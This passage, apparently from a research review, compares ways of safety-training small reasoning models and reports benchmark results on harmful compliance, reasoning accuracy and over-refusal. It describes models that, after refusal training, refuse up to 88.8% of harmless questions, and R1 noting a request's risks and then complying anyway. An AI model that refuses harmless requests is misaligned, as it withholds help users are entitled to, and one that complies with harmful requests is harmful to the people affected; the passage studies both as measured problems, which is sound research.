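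Latif and colleagues suggest that GRPO stalled because the answers in a group all earned full reward, which left it nothing to learn from. With the protective system prompt in place, all eight answers to a harmful request could be refusals. In a set of 30 prompts, each prompt would come up about 80 times during training and soon stop providing a learning signal. Evolution strategies compare whole models on batches of 10 prompts, where exact ties are unlikely. The researchers did not count the uniform groups, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It is plausible even for the larger run, because the untreated model had already answered 583 of that set's 800 harmful prompts safely.

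The anchored run used thirty prompts, but it generated 90,000 answers for the judge to score, about 3,000 per prompt, while GRPO generated 19,200. The method reduces the work of writing and collecting prompts but needs a lot of judging. Each result comes from a single run, and Claude Opus 4.8 both provided the training reward and scored the test. However, scoring with SORRY-Bench's own judge showed a similar improvement, with compliance on the original requests falling from 38.5% to 19.0%.

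Latif and colleagues describe the result as restoring safety because the repaired model roughly matches the 10.5% they measured for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B. If VibeThinker-3B began as a base model, it had no such safety training to restore. In that case, the experiment shows that a reasoning model trained from a base model can reach the safety level of a small instruct model.

### How far 1,000 examples go

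The published results for STAR-1 on the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model are hard to reconcile. Latif and colleagues report that, in tests by STAR-1's creators, the average share of safe responses rose from 45.4% to 93.3%. Jia and colleagues found that the refusal rate on AIR-Bench rose from 26% to 59%. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench fell only from 57.0% to 53.0%.

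Different requests and judges explain some of this, and the training settings may also have differed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on the same 1,000 examples cut the R1-distilled Llama 8B model's HarmBench rate from 52.3% to 21.3%. Both models began as base models and learned to reason from R1, so the choice of base model can affect later safety training as much as any difference between base and instruct models.

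How closely the examples match the model's writing style may be just as important. Jia and colleagues found that training on the STAR-1 responses, which R1 generated, raised the R1-distilled Qwen model's average safety score on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which has a different architecture and training history, rose by only 0.02. The STAR-1 text was also less predictable to Granite. Granite was safer to begin with, so it had less room to improve, but the distilled model overtook it after training.

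RL avoids much of this dependence because the model learns from its own answers. When Jia and colleagues used STAR-1's prompts for RL, with a reward model scoring the responses, the R1-distilled Qwen model's AIR-Bench refusal rate reached 66%, compared with 59% for SFT. Its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. Qwen3-8B's AIR-Bench refusal rate rose from 40% to 58% with RL, compared with 51% for SFT. They used REINFORCE++, which in its standard form compares rewards across a batch of prompts, so training can still make answers less likely when every answer to a prompt is unsafe.

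### The safety tax

The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax*, a March 2025 paper in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on direct refusals and found that the models became worse at reasoning. *RealSafe-R1* attributes such losses to short refusals teaching a model to answer in a way inconsistent with the long reasoning it learned earlier.

Chen and colleagues applied the direct-refusal method to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning column shows the average score on four mathematics and science tests, and the last column shows the share of harmless XSTest questions each model refused.

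| Model | StrongREJECT harm | Reasoning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% → 3.2% | 74.5% → 74.3% | 0.8% → 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 1.9% | 76.1% → 78.0% | 0.4% → 37.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.6% → 33.6% | 69.2% → 67.6% | 1.2% → 43.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 54.0% → 0.6% | 67.7% → 62.9% | 0.4% → 50.0% |

Only the distilled Llama model lost much reasoning ability. The larger problem was that all four models came to refuse between a third and a half of harmless questions. Mathematics tests alone would have shown almost no harm from direct refusals in the other three models.

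RealSafe-R1 tried to preserve reasoning ability during safety training by having R1 write the safety examples, so that the distilled models would learn refusals in a familiar style. R1 often noted the risks of a harmful request and then complied anyway, so the researchers instructed it to refuse whenever it found a clear danger. They kept 10,000 responses to direct harmful requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks, and trained the models on them for one epoch.

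On plain StrongREJECT requests, the harm score fell to zero at all five model sizes. The paper reports that reasoning did not suffer, and the average of its five general tests hardly changed. But that average includes TruthfulQA, a measure of truthfulness on which scores rose at every size. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell slightly, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, at four of the five sizes. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell at all five.

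Over-refusal was again the greater problem, especially in the small models. The 7B version refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless questions outright, up from 8.4%, and the 32B version refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%. All 15,000 training prompts called for a refusal, so the models had no examples of suspicious-looking questions that they should answer. TARS and Beacon also trained on harmless prompts, and Beacon kept over-refusal at 1.2% or below in the four models above.

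Poorly chosen safety data can reduce a model's reasoning accuracy with little or no gain in safety. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the R2D-R1 dataset, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.1%, while its AttaQ safety score rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. Fine-tuning on the SafeChain dataset lowered the safety score to 0.49 and also reduced accuracy.

Jia and colleagues suspect that SFT makes models explore less. They measured the R1-distilled Qwen model's uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in its solutions to AIME problems. Average uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1 but only to 3.00 after RL. The link between this uncertainty and reasoning ability is weaker than they suggest, because the SFT model's AIME 2024 score did not fall. However, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 1.7 points, while the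 RL model's score did not fall.

### What the starting model leaves behind

Safety training doesn't always erase the differences between models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, from April 2026, found that unsafe behaviour from the underlying model can persist after a model has learned to reason about safety. Beacon's results fit this. After the same training, the two Qwen3 models gave harmful responses to 3% and 4% of HarmBench requests, while the R1-distilled models, which had begun with more harmful behaviour, did so for 21% and 31%.

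These models differ in far more than their starting checkpoints, so Beacon's results can't show whether starting from a base model leaves more harmful behavior than starting from an instruct model. None of the repair studies discussed here applied the same safety recipe to two reasoning models that differed only in their starting checkpoint. *AlphaAlign* comes close, since it trained both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B, but the instruct version also received a helpfulness reward, and neither had been through reasoning RL. RealSafe-R1 covers only the DeepSeek distilled models that began as base models. Training DeepSeek's 70B distilled model on the same 15,000 examples would have added one that began as an instruct model, though it is much larger than the others.

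A proper test would put the base and instruct versions of one model through identical reasoning RL, then give both the same safety training in increasing amounts. It would record how much each needed to reach, say, 5% harmful compliance, and how reasoning and over-refusal changed. These studies show that a small dataset can repair either kind of model, but until someone reports such a comparison, we can't tell which kind needs less safety training.

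Less safe models could be the better starting point. Kim and colleagues suggest trying TARS on models with no safety training, or on models deliberately trained to be harmful, because their more varied answers might give RL more to learn from. The equal-reward formula supports this only if those models sometimes refuse. A model that always complied would need a protective prompt, a few demonstrations or safe reference answers before it could learn anything from GRPO.
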